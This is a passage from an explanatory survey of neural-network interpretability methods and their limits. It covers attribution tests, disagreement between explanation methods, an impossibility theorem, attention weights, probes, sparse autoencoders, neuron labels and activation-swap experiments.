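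Someone who put the tag there can easily check whether the heatmap marks it, but a developer looking for faults in a real network doesn't know whether there is a tag, a hospital's label or something subtler. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore trained networks on known shortcuts and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who didn't know what to look for. They tested attributions, concept-based explanations, and methods that identify influential training examples.

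They found these explanations ineffective in that situation, especially for shortcuts that don't look like an object, such as a blurred background. This fits the fact that a heatmap shows where the network relies on the image, but not which property it uses there. A tag is in one place, so a bright spot over it is informative once someone notices it. Blur covers the whole background, and a heatmap that marks the background could equally mean the network relies on grass or colour.

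Attributions also seemed to show that networks relied on a shortcut when they did not. A developer who acted on such a heatmap would try to fix a fault the network does not have.

Planted shortcuts are artificial. A network trained on data with one strong, simple shortcut may be easier to explain than a network that combines hundreds of weak cues, so failing this test is stronger evidence against an explanation method than passing it is in the method's favor. Still, this is the only one of these tests that checks an explanation against a known cause.

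### Why a method can pass one test and fail another

For each test one can think of a useless or unfaithful method that would do well.

| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | What could pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized weights | The heatmap ignores what the network learned | Fresh random numbers for every heatmap |
| Deletion and insertion | The ranking has nothing to do with how the network reacts to hidden regions | A ranking that exploits the network's reaction to the paint |
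| Remove and retrain | The marked pixels contain little information about the class | A program that outlines the main object |
| Constant shift | The scores depend on how someone recorded the input | An edge detector, since a constant shift moves no edges |
| Planted cause | The method misses this kind of shortcut | A method that notices small, visible tags and nothing else |

Failing a test is not conclusive either, as the objections to randomization and the X-ray marker show. Test results conflict most clearly for Guided Backprop. It failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test, but when Binder and colleagues covered regions with patches from a blurred copy of the image, it predicted the effect on the network's score substantially better than the gradient or integrated gradients did. Both results can be right, because image networks generally rely on the outlines and textures of objects,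 so a method that picks these out will often mark regions that matter, whichever network it is applied to. Its heatmaps would be accurate for many photographs but would not help anyone discover that a particular network had learned to rely on the snow.

The gradient is computed directly from the network's weights, so it changes when they do. But it can fail a removal test, because removing inputs is a much larger change than the gradient describes. The fire alarm's gradient is (0, 0), for example, even though removing both readings silences the alarm.

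## Why explanations of one output disagree

For the same two readings, the gradient gives each of the fire alarm's sensors a score of 0, while Shapley values give each 1/2. The alarm's formula shows that both results are correct and what each one measures, but someone who runs two methods on a network with millions of parameters sees only that the lists of important features differ.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. Twenty-four thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, because a LIME weight and a Shapley value are different quantities. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with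 what sign.

### How large the disagreements are

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Suppose two methods explain a loan decision with these top three features:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (+) | Income (−) |
| 2 | Debt (−) | Employment (+) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Debt (−) |

Feature agreement is 2/3, because both lists contain income and debt. Rank agreement is 1/3, because only income has the same position in both, and sign agreement is 1/3, because only debt has the same sign. Signed rank agreement is 0, because no feature has both the same position and the same sign. Two other measures compare how the methods order a set of features that the user chooses.

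The researchers applied these measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. For a network that classified 4,937 criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation). For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words.

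For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same image regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

High feature agreement on the defendant data means little, because two random selections of five of the seven features share 71% of their features on average. Random sampling probably doesn't cause most of the disagreement, because the researchers either increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much or used far more samples than usual.

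### How people choose between explanations

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the network that classified defendants. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the pairs that included it, but the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another third concerned how well the explanation matched the participant's intuition, a criterion that favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

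In the study, 86% of responses revealed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements, but this figure is based on only 14 people, those who said they met disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity. Using a measure requires choosing one, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* observes that there are now so many that users are still unsure how to proceed.

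Explanations of one output can disagree because the methods measure different things, the input changed slightly, the explanations describe different networks, or several explanations fit the same network equally well. Because the causes differ, no rule of thumb for handling disagreements can work in every case.

### Methods that measure different things

Deng and colleagues assume that only one attribution can be truly faithful, so they infer from the differences between heatmaps that some methods must be unfaithful. The fire alarm is a counterexample to that assumption, and faithful attributions can differ even when the model is transparent. For the formula 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ with readings of 1 and 3, the gradient ranks *x*₁ first (2 against 1) because it measures each reading's effect per unit, while multiplying the gradient by the input ranks *x*₂ first (3 against 2) because it measures each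 reading's contribution to the total.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods each find the linear formula that best approximates the network over some neighbourhood, a set of inputs related to the original. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and in whether the formula has to match the network's outputs or its slopes.

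| Method | Neighbourhood | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Copies with vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Copies with moderate noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Copies with moderate noise | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | Copies scaled down very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Copies scaled down by any amount, to zero | Slopes |
| LIME | Copies with features removed, mostly only a few | Outputs |
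| Kernel SHAP | Copies with features removed, weighted as in Shapley's formula | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Copies with one feature removed | Outputs |

In the fire alarm example, the integrated gradients scores of 1/3 and 2/3 are average slopes along the path from the baseline. They are also the slopes of the best-matching linear formula, because such a formula has only one slope per reading, and the constant with the smallest average squared error is the mean. In the gradient's neighbourhood, the alarm level is constant, so the best slopes are both 0.

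Differences in neighbourhood account for a pattern in Krishna and colleagues' results for defendants. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which has a similar neighbourhood, and integrated gradients agreed closely with the gradient multiplied by the input, for the same reason, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. For photographs, the gradient and SmoothGrad disagreed too. This may be because an image network's slopes vary a lot within the range of the noise, and SmoothGrad is only guaranteed to approach the gradient as the noise shrinks to zero.

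Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any formula of the permitted simple kind can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error is at least *d* in some other neighbourhood. They prove this by constructing a neighbourhood around the input where the explanation fits worst.

For the fire alarm and linear formulas, *d* is 1/3. The formula 1/3 + (*x*₁ + 2*x*₂)/3 is off by at most 1/3, and no linear formula has a smaller maximum error. The formula *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ is exact while the level is rising, but it gives 3 instead of 1 when both sensors read 1. The best weights therefore differ between a room with a little smoke and a room on fire.

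Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without first specifying a neighbourhood. They also propose that, at minimum, a method should recover the original formula if the network is linear. This requirement can rule out bad methods, but it can't determine whether a doctor should compare a scan with slightly noisier scans or with scans that have regions missing. The framework also doesn't cover Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop or DeepLIFT, so it can't account for disagreements that involve them.

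### Small changes to the input

Two photographs of the same scene, taken a moment apart, may receive the same classification but different heatmaps. Researchers have also searched for such pairs. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes attributional attacks, which alter an image slightly so that the predicted class stays the same but the attributions change a great deal.

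The fire alarm shows this instability at the point where its level stops rising. When both readings are 0.33, the level is 0.99 and the gradient is (1, 2). When both are 0.34, the level is 1 and the gradient is (0, 0). Integrated gradients barely changes, from (0.33, 0.66) to about (0.333, 0.667), because it averages over the whole path. But someone who wants to know whether a little more heat would raise the level needs the gradient, despite its instability, because more heat would raise the level at 0.33 but not at 0.34.

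Kiourti and colleagues object to the usual way of testing explanations for instability, which treats two images as similar if their pixels are similar. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction led the network to misclassify about half of the altered images. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. If the network responds so differently to two images, their explanations should differ too, and the instability comes from the network rather than the explanation method.

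They therefore count an altered image as similar only if the network's final score for the predicted class also stays within a set distance of the original score. They find such images by training a separate image-generating network for each original. This test is fairer, but a network can give two images the same score for different reasons, as the staircase network with dimmers showed.

Stability can also conflict with usefulness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that attributions that vary continuously with the input can fail to give correct advice near points where the right direction of change switches. For example, if one loan applicant should borrow less and a nearly identical one should borrow more, correct advice has to change abruptly between them.

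### Equally accurate networks

Suppose smoke and heat readings were equal in all the data used to train and test a fire alarm. Training could then produce one alarm that uses only smoke and another that uses only heat, and both would be right on every test case. Explanations that name smoke for the first alarm and heat for the second would both be faithful. For this reason, retraining a network from different random starting values could change its explanations without reducing its accuracy.

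Averaging the outputs of several networks can hide differences in what each network relies on. Poplin and colleagues averaged the outputs of ten networks for their retinal predictions. If an explanation method satisfies linearity, its explanation of that average is the average of its explanations of the ten networks. If five networks relied on the optic disc and five on the vessels, the averaged explanation would look the same as if all ten relied on both.

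Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, give related evidence from chest X-rays. They trained three networks with different architectures to distinguish healthy lungs from four conditions, and all three reached an AUC above 0.99. For each network, they compared heatmaps from before and after the last phase of training, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. They measured overlap as the area marked in both heatmaps divided by the area marked in either. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are variants of Grad-CAM.

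| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 seems the most stable according to one method and DenseNet201 according to the other, so a hospital could rank the two networks differently by switching methods. Elangovan and Ting call this change in ranking a complete reversal, but ResNet50V2 comes last both times. The study also shows that similar accuracy does not guarantee similar behaviour in the heatmaps. It does not show directly that equally accurate networks rely on different parts of an X-ray, because Elangovan and Ting compared each network with its own earlier version, not with the other networks.

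### Several accounts of one network

Several explanations may fit the evidence even when the network, input and question are the same. Suppose someone fits a linear surrogate to the fire alarm using only readings below 1/3 in which smoke and heat are equal. The formulas 3*x*₁, 3*x*₂ and *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ all match the alarm exactly on these readings, so more samples of the same kind would not distinguish them.

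Language researchers argued for a long time about this kind of ambiguity in attention weights. A network with attention turns each word into a list of numbers, gives each list a weight, and passes the weighted sum to later layers. The weights add up to 1, and readers can easily take the highly weighted words to be the reasons for the output.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested this on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The attention weights generally correlated only weakly with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the trained network fixed and, for each text, searched for very different weights that left the output almost unchanged, which they often found. They concluded that one can't present the original weights as the explanation of the output if other weights would have led to the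 same result.

Different weightings of the same words can produce the same output. For example, if three words have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weighted sum is 2 whether all the weight is on the middle word or split equally between the other two. In a recurrent network, each word's numbers also contain information about its neighbours, so shifting weight from one word to another may change the output only slightly.

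Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network computes its attention weights from the text using trained parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every text, and there might be no trained network that would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to imitate the original outputs with different attention weights. This was possible to some extent, but harder than altering the weights one text at a time.

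Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. The original weights helped it more than the imitating networks' weights did, so the original weights contained real information about which words mattered. On some tasks, however, a network with equal weights for all words did about as well as one with trained attention. Those tasks can't settle the argument, because attention contributes little to them. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

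The two papers partly address different claims. Jain and Wallace's result is strong evidence against the claim that a network gave an output because it attended to certain words and would have given a different one if it had not. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply supports the more modest claim that attention weights describe a real step in the computation and can be informative about the words. A heatmap of attention weights does not show which claim its author is making.

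### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues ask what someone can conclude from an attribution when the network could be one of many. They want to know how the output changes if one feature of one input moves up or down by at most δ and everything else stays the same. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise their score, and a radiologist whether changes to a watermark would affect a diagnosis.

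The user has two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling", and chooses between them using only the attribution. The theorem has four premises:

| Premise | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Rich model class | The network could show either behaviour near the input and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere |
| Distant baseline | At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of values in question |
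| Completeness | The scores add up to the output minus the average output for the baseline |
| Linearity | If the output is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score its own function would get alone |

Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the last two. The conclusion concerns two rates, each taken for the network on which the user does worst. Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Under the four premises,

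specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the scores comes with a better guarantee than a coin.

The proof constructs networks that behave differently near the input but get the same score. Suppose two networks use only one feature, which is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, and the user asks about values from 0.8 to 1.2. Network A's output always equals the feature, so it rises throughout that range. Network B's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.2 when the feature is 0.8, then falls to 1 at the input and to 0.8 when the feature is 1.2.

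Linearity implies that the feature's score is the same as if it were the only feature. Completeness implies that this score equals the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is 1 − 0 = 1 for both networks. The score therefore can't show whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. Any score is compatible with any behaviour in the range, because the score also depends on the output at the baseline. For example, changing network B's output at the baseline from 0 to 5, and adjusting the line that leads from there to 0.8, changes the score to −4 without affecting anything near the input.

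The same argument applies to a score of 0. A feature gets 0 here whenever the output is the same at the input and the baseline, however steep the curve is in between. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from research on eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio (a measure of patients' relative risk). The scores alone do not justify that conclusion, though the theorem doesn't prove it false.

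### How much depends on the premises

The richness premise is the easiest to question. ReLU networks can represent any function made of straight-line pieces, so the premise is true of what they could compute, but training might rarely produce anything like network B. If the user knew the network was linear, most attribution methods would identify its behaviour correctly. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses a different approach and similarly finds that local explanations of complex models become informative only with added assumptions about how simple or robust the model is. Assuming a limit on steepness isn't enough, since Bilodeau and colleagues' result still holds under that limit.

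They also show that errors are frequent even in cases that aren't contrived. One example is the family of curves *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. At *x* = 1, with a baseline for which *x*ⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1, any complete and linear method gives a score with the opposite sign to the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular data sets and three sets of images. They changed one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and compared the network's response with the response inferred from the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

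The tabular results are strong evidence that training doesn't generally make the two methods reliable. The image results are weaker evidence, because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature, while people who use heatmaps look at whole regions. The researchers also calculated integrated gradients with only 20 steps, the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

The theorem applies only to complete methods. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, which is not complete, can perfectly distinguish sensitive from insensitive features if the changes to the features are small enough, even where complete and linear methods have no guarantee. It loses this advantage for larger changes. LIME also falls outside the theorem because its scores need not add up to a particular total, but this doesn't show that the scores are right.

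The baseline premise fails if the baseline is close to the input. Suppose a lender uses the same applicant with a slightly lower income as the baseline for integrated gradients. All other features get a score of 0, and by completeness the score for income equals the difference between the two outputs. This score reliably measures the effect of that change in income, but the lender could get the same number by running the network twice and subtracting.

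The theorem's conclusion also depends on what question the attribution is used to answer. Integrated gradients correctly divides the difference between an output and its baseline output among the input features, according to its own rule, but it is a mistake to use that division to predict what would happen if a feature changed.

### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network on the inputs needed to answer it. They apply this to a feature that may be spurious, such as a watermark. Suppose the output is 0 if the feature has no effect, and reaches at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ if it does. Suppose also that the output never changes faster than *L* per unit. A peak of height ε then takes a distance of at least ε/*L* on each side to fall to 0, so the output is above 0 for at least 2ε/(*L*δ) of the range,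 provided the peak is not at the edge.

If the user tries *n* random values and reports an effect whenever one appears, there are no false alarms, and the chance of detecting a real effect is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five runs have a 92% chance of detecting it. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. An ordinary photograph has far too many pixels for this, so users have to test larger changes, such as removing the whole watermark.

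Direct queries also require a value for *L*, which users often don't know, and they can involve unrealistic inputs, as other methods do. But the user can see which inputs produced the answer. Two people who agree on the question and on the inputs to try will get the same outputs from the same network, which removes this source of disagreement.

### When agreement is evidence

It is natural to trust an explanation more when several methods give it. Schuster and Boge (2025) examine this idea in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, using the biologist Richard Levins's saying that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". Results from methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to agree by accident.

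Their first criterion, explanatory robustness, requires different methods to give matching explanations of the same output. In symbols, *X*(*z*) and *X̂*(*z*) are two methods' explanations of the input and output *z*, and φ translates one into the form of the other, for instance by drawing Shapley values as a heatmap. The distance *d* between them has to stay within a tolerance that depends on the setting:

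*d*(*X*(*z*), φ(*X̂*(*z*))) < ε

The methods must also give different explanations for sufficiently different cases. Otherwise, two programs that always highlighted the centre of a photograph would pass the test. Schuster and Boge add that the methods must have the same goal, so a mismatch between the gradient and Shapley values need not count against either.

Since several methods can agree and all be wrong, Schuster and Boge first require each method to pass a test they call explanation method robustness: it must give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Some heatmaps stayed similar when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights, which Schuster and Boge count as a failure to distinguish different cases. They also count it as a failure when heatmaps changed after Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to the input, because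 the cases were similar and the explanations should have been too.

Agreement between two explanation methods is stronger evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. Suppose each method correctly identifies the top feature out of ten 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right feature 36% of the time and on a wrong one less than 2% of the time, so an agreed answer is right about 95% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree, and an agreed answer is right only 60% of the time.

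Attribution methods often share sources of error. LIME and Kernel SHAP reached a rank correlation of 0.90 when both hid the same regions of each photograph, so a bad division into regions would affect both. Slack and colleagues exploited a similar overlap by building discriminatory models that behaved harmlessly on the artificial inputs that both methods create. Suppose such a model used race for real applicants and credit history for artificial ones. Both methods could name credit history and miss the discrimination. They could still satisfy both criteria by giving similar applicants similar explanations and distinguishing applicants with different credit histories.

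The networks in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof are an even more extreme case. All complete and linear methods give the same score for network A and network B, so the methods agree, but a user can't tell from the score whether the output is rising or falling. Adding SHAP to integrated gradients would give the user no new information.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanation methods disagree by training the network for agreement. If training makes the network closer to linear around each input, the methods may agree because the network has become easier to describe. But agreement is weaker evidence when developers have trained for it, since the network may have changed only in ways that the chosen methods detect.

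Schuster and Boge present their criteria as necessary for trust, not as proof that an explanation is correct. Even as necessary conditions, the criteria are too strict for networks like the staircase with dimmers, where a faithful explanation has to change abruptly. Their paper is purely conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often explanations that meet both criteria are correct. They leave that to future experiments where the correct explanation is known.

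## Giving names to values inside the network

Attributions explain an output in terms of the input, without describing the activations in between. Researchers also try to describe these activations in words, for example by saying that a hidden unit stands for "both switches are up".

Such a statement combines three claims: the activations contain this information, the network uses it, and the name is right. The first can be true when the second is false. Suppose we add a third hidden unit, *h*₃ = *x*₁, to the staircase network and give it a weight of 0 in both final scores. This unit contains the position of the first switch, but the network doesn't use it, because changing its value never changes the output.

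The network does use *h*₂. When both switches are up, forcing *h*₂ from 1 to 0 raises the score for "on" from 0 to 14, and the light comes on. "Both switches are up" is a good name for *h*₂ as long as the inputs are switches. With dimmers, *h*₂ is already 0.2 when both are at 0.6, so "the inputs add up to more than 1" is a better name.

### Probes and concept vectors

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on inputs for which the property is known, records the activations *a* at one layer, and fits

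*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w* · *a* + *b*))

where *p* is the estimated probability of the property, *w* contains one weight per unit and *b* is a constant. The network's own weights stay fixed. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property.

A powerful probe, though, may compute a value itself instead of reading it from the network. A nonlinear probe given only the positions of the two switches can learn to compute whether the light should be on, even though the network hasn't computed anything yet. A linear probe like the one above can't do this, which is a reason to prefer it.

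Even an accurate linear probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which properties such as verb tense didn't help with the task. Their probes could still read these properties from the activations with accuracy well above chance.

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds a check on whether the output responds to a concept. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the researcher collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The concept vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the stripes. The sensitivity of the zebra score *s* for a photograph is its slope in that direction:

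*S* = ∇*s*(*a*) · *v*

If a layer has two units with slopes of 3 and 1, and *v* is (0.6, −0.8), then *S* is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive. Because a meaningless vector can get a high score by chance, the researcher repeats the procedure with different random pictures and compares the scores with those of vectors that separate two random sets of pictures.

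The TCAV score counts how often a concept's effect is positive and ignores how large the effect is, so a concept that barely affects the zebra score can still get 100% if its effect is always positive. If most of the striped pictures show fabric, the vector named for stripes may also partly stand for fabric.

### Present in the activations but not used

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from words instead of example pictures. Their Jacobian lens finds, for each token (a word or part of a word) in a language model's vocabulary, the direction in the activations that on average makes the model more inclined to produce that token, now or later. For each layer, they calculate

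*J* = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_t, for *t*′ ≥ *t*

where *h*_t is the activation vector at position *t* in the text and *h*_final,t′ is the final layer's vector at the same or a later position. The average covers a thousand texts. Multiplying *J* by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores gives one direction per token. The tokens whose directions best match an activation serve as its description.

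Gurnee and colleagues gave Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and set it four kinds of task. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four. They then replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" direction. When asked for the passage's language, the model now answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

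The lens alone could not have revealed this difference between the tasks. The model must have used some information about the language to continue in Spanish, so the result shows only that it didn't rely on this direction. A network can hold the same information in several forms, and a probe may find one but miss the one the model uses.

### Building a dictionary of features

Probes and concept vectors find only concepts that someone thought to look for, and the lens is limited to single tokens. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own list of features from activations. It has two parts, an encoder that turns the activations *a* into a list of feature strengths *z*, and a decoder that tries to rebuild *a* from them:

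*z* = max(0, *W*_enc(*a* − *b*_pre) + *b*_enc)

*â* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_pre

Each column of *W*_dec is one entry in the dictionary, a direction that stands for a feature. There are more entries than units, so the features can outnumber the units that encode them. Training minimizes

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing the activations, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions but less accurate reconstructions. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses a common variant, TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features.

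Recall the two units that encode fur as (1, 0), wheels as (0, 1) and water as (1, 1). The activation (2, 2) could be fur and wheels with a strength of 2 each, or water alone. If every dictionary direction has length 1, water needs a strength of 2.83, while fur and wheels need 4 in total. With λ at 0.1, the penalties are 0.28 and 0.40, so the autoencoder prefers water. (Without a fixed length, it could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.)

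For the rare photograph with both fur and wheels, such as a dog on a skateboard, the autoencoder would therefore activate its entry for water and still reconstruct the activations perfectly. Features that always occur together cause the opposite problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every animal in the data with fur also has whiskers, the autoencoder is penalized less for using one entry for the pair than for using two separate entries.

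### Labelling the features

Training does not name the features. Šekrst and Geld (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the loss is just as low if nobody can interpret them. To name a feature, someone has to look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and write down what those inputs have in common.

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of single units, or neurons, in the language model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and proposed a label. A model then used only the label to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and a program scored the label by comparing the predictions with the real values. Researchers later applied this kind of labelling to the entries of sparse autoencoders.

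A good score shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, at least in text similar to the test text. But the label may describe something that only accompanies the real cause. If every passage about courts in the data is also formal, "legal topics" and "formal style" would predict the activations equally well.

Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a label can depend on the data. They read the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer of the language model BERT. These sentences suggested a clear meaning for the neuron. Sentences from a second data set suggested a different meaning, and sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of books, suggested a third. According to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined showed an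 average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four data sets.

One remedy is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, which combines many smaller collections, and studied only neurons that promote a particular next token. It argues that such neurons are more likely to behave consistently, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all come from one type of text.

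Looking only at the strongest examples also hides errors. Suppose the ten passages that activate a neuron most strongly all contain years, so the labeller names it "years". In a test of 100 passages with years and 100 without, the neuron might be active on 40 of the first group and 20 of the second. A third of its activations would then be on passages without years, and it would be inactive on 60% of the passages with them.

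Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's neuron labels by treating each one as a claim that the neuron is active for all text about a concept and for no other text. They also tested whether the concept affected the model's output through that neuron. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons carried little or none of the concepts' effect on the output.

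The missing effects don't prove the labels wrong. A concept may be spread over many neurons, so changing one does little even if that neuron responds to the concept. Huang and colleagues question whether single neurons are the right level for explanations. It remains unclear whether the entries of a sparse autoencoder, which combine many neurons, deserve more trust.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states the proponents' case in its title. But Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights and found that automated scores for the features' labels did not distinguish these models from trained ones (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

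A feature of a network with random weights can have an accurate label. Different words still produce different activations, so a feature might be active whenever the text contains "whale", and the label "whale" would predict this well. A high score for predicting activations is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network learned the concept. As with heatmaps, the score is more informative when compared with the score for the same network with random weights.

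### Different dictionaries for one network

If a sparse autoencoder discovered the features a network really uses, training it again should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 entries, trained on activations from one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Such differences appeared in three language models. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more stable than the TopK variant.

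The size of the dictionary matters too. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that the smaller dictionaries had missed some information. They also trained a second autoencoder on the entries of the first. Many entries were combinations of others, so the larger dictionaries did not consist of basic units. An entry for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

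The example with fur, wheels and water shows why neither dictionary has to be wrong. A dictionary with only fur and wheels can rebuild every activation, and so can one that also has water. A second autoencoder could break the water direction, (1, 1), into the sum of the fur and wheels directions. But water is not made of fur and wheels, so being able to break down a direction doesn't prove that the concept it represents can be broken down the same way.

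Both groups still consider sparse autoencoders useful. Paulo and Belrose call the result a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. This defence is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that the dictionary lists the network's own concepts. For example, a report that a model has no feature for deception may be wrong, because another dictionary might contain one.

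### Testing a name by changing the activation

Researchers can use an activation's name to predict what will happen if someone changes it. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" was active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

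The change to the capital of California is much better evidence for the feature's name than a change to some arbitrary answer would be. If the feature had stood for Dallas, or for American places in general, we would have had no reason to expect that answer. The features came from a second network that imitates the original, but the original model produced the new answer, so a badly misleading imitation would probably have failed the test.

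Gurnee and colleagues ran similar tests with the Jacobian lens. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

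In 50 questions of this type, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the exchange produced the predicted answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" direction might already have contained some of the answer "8", so that exchanging it changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also exchanged the answers' own directions. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model computed the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs.

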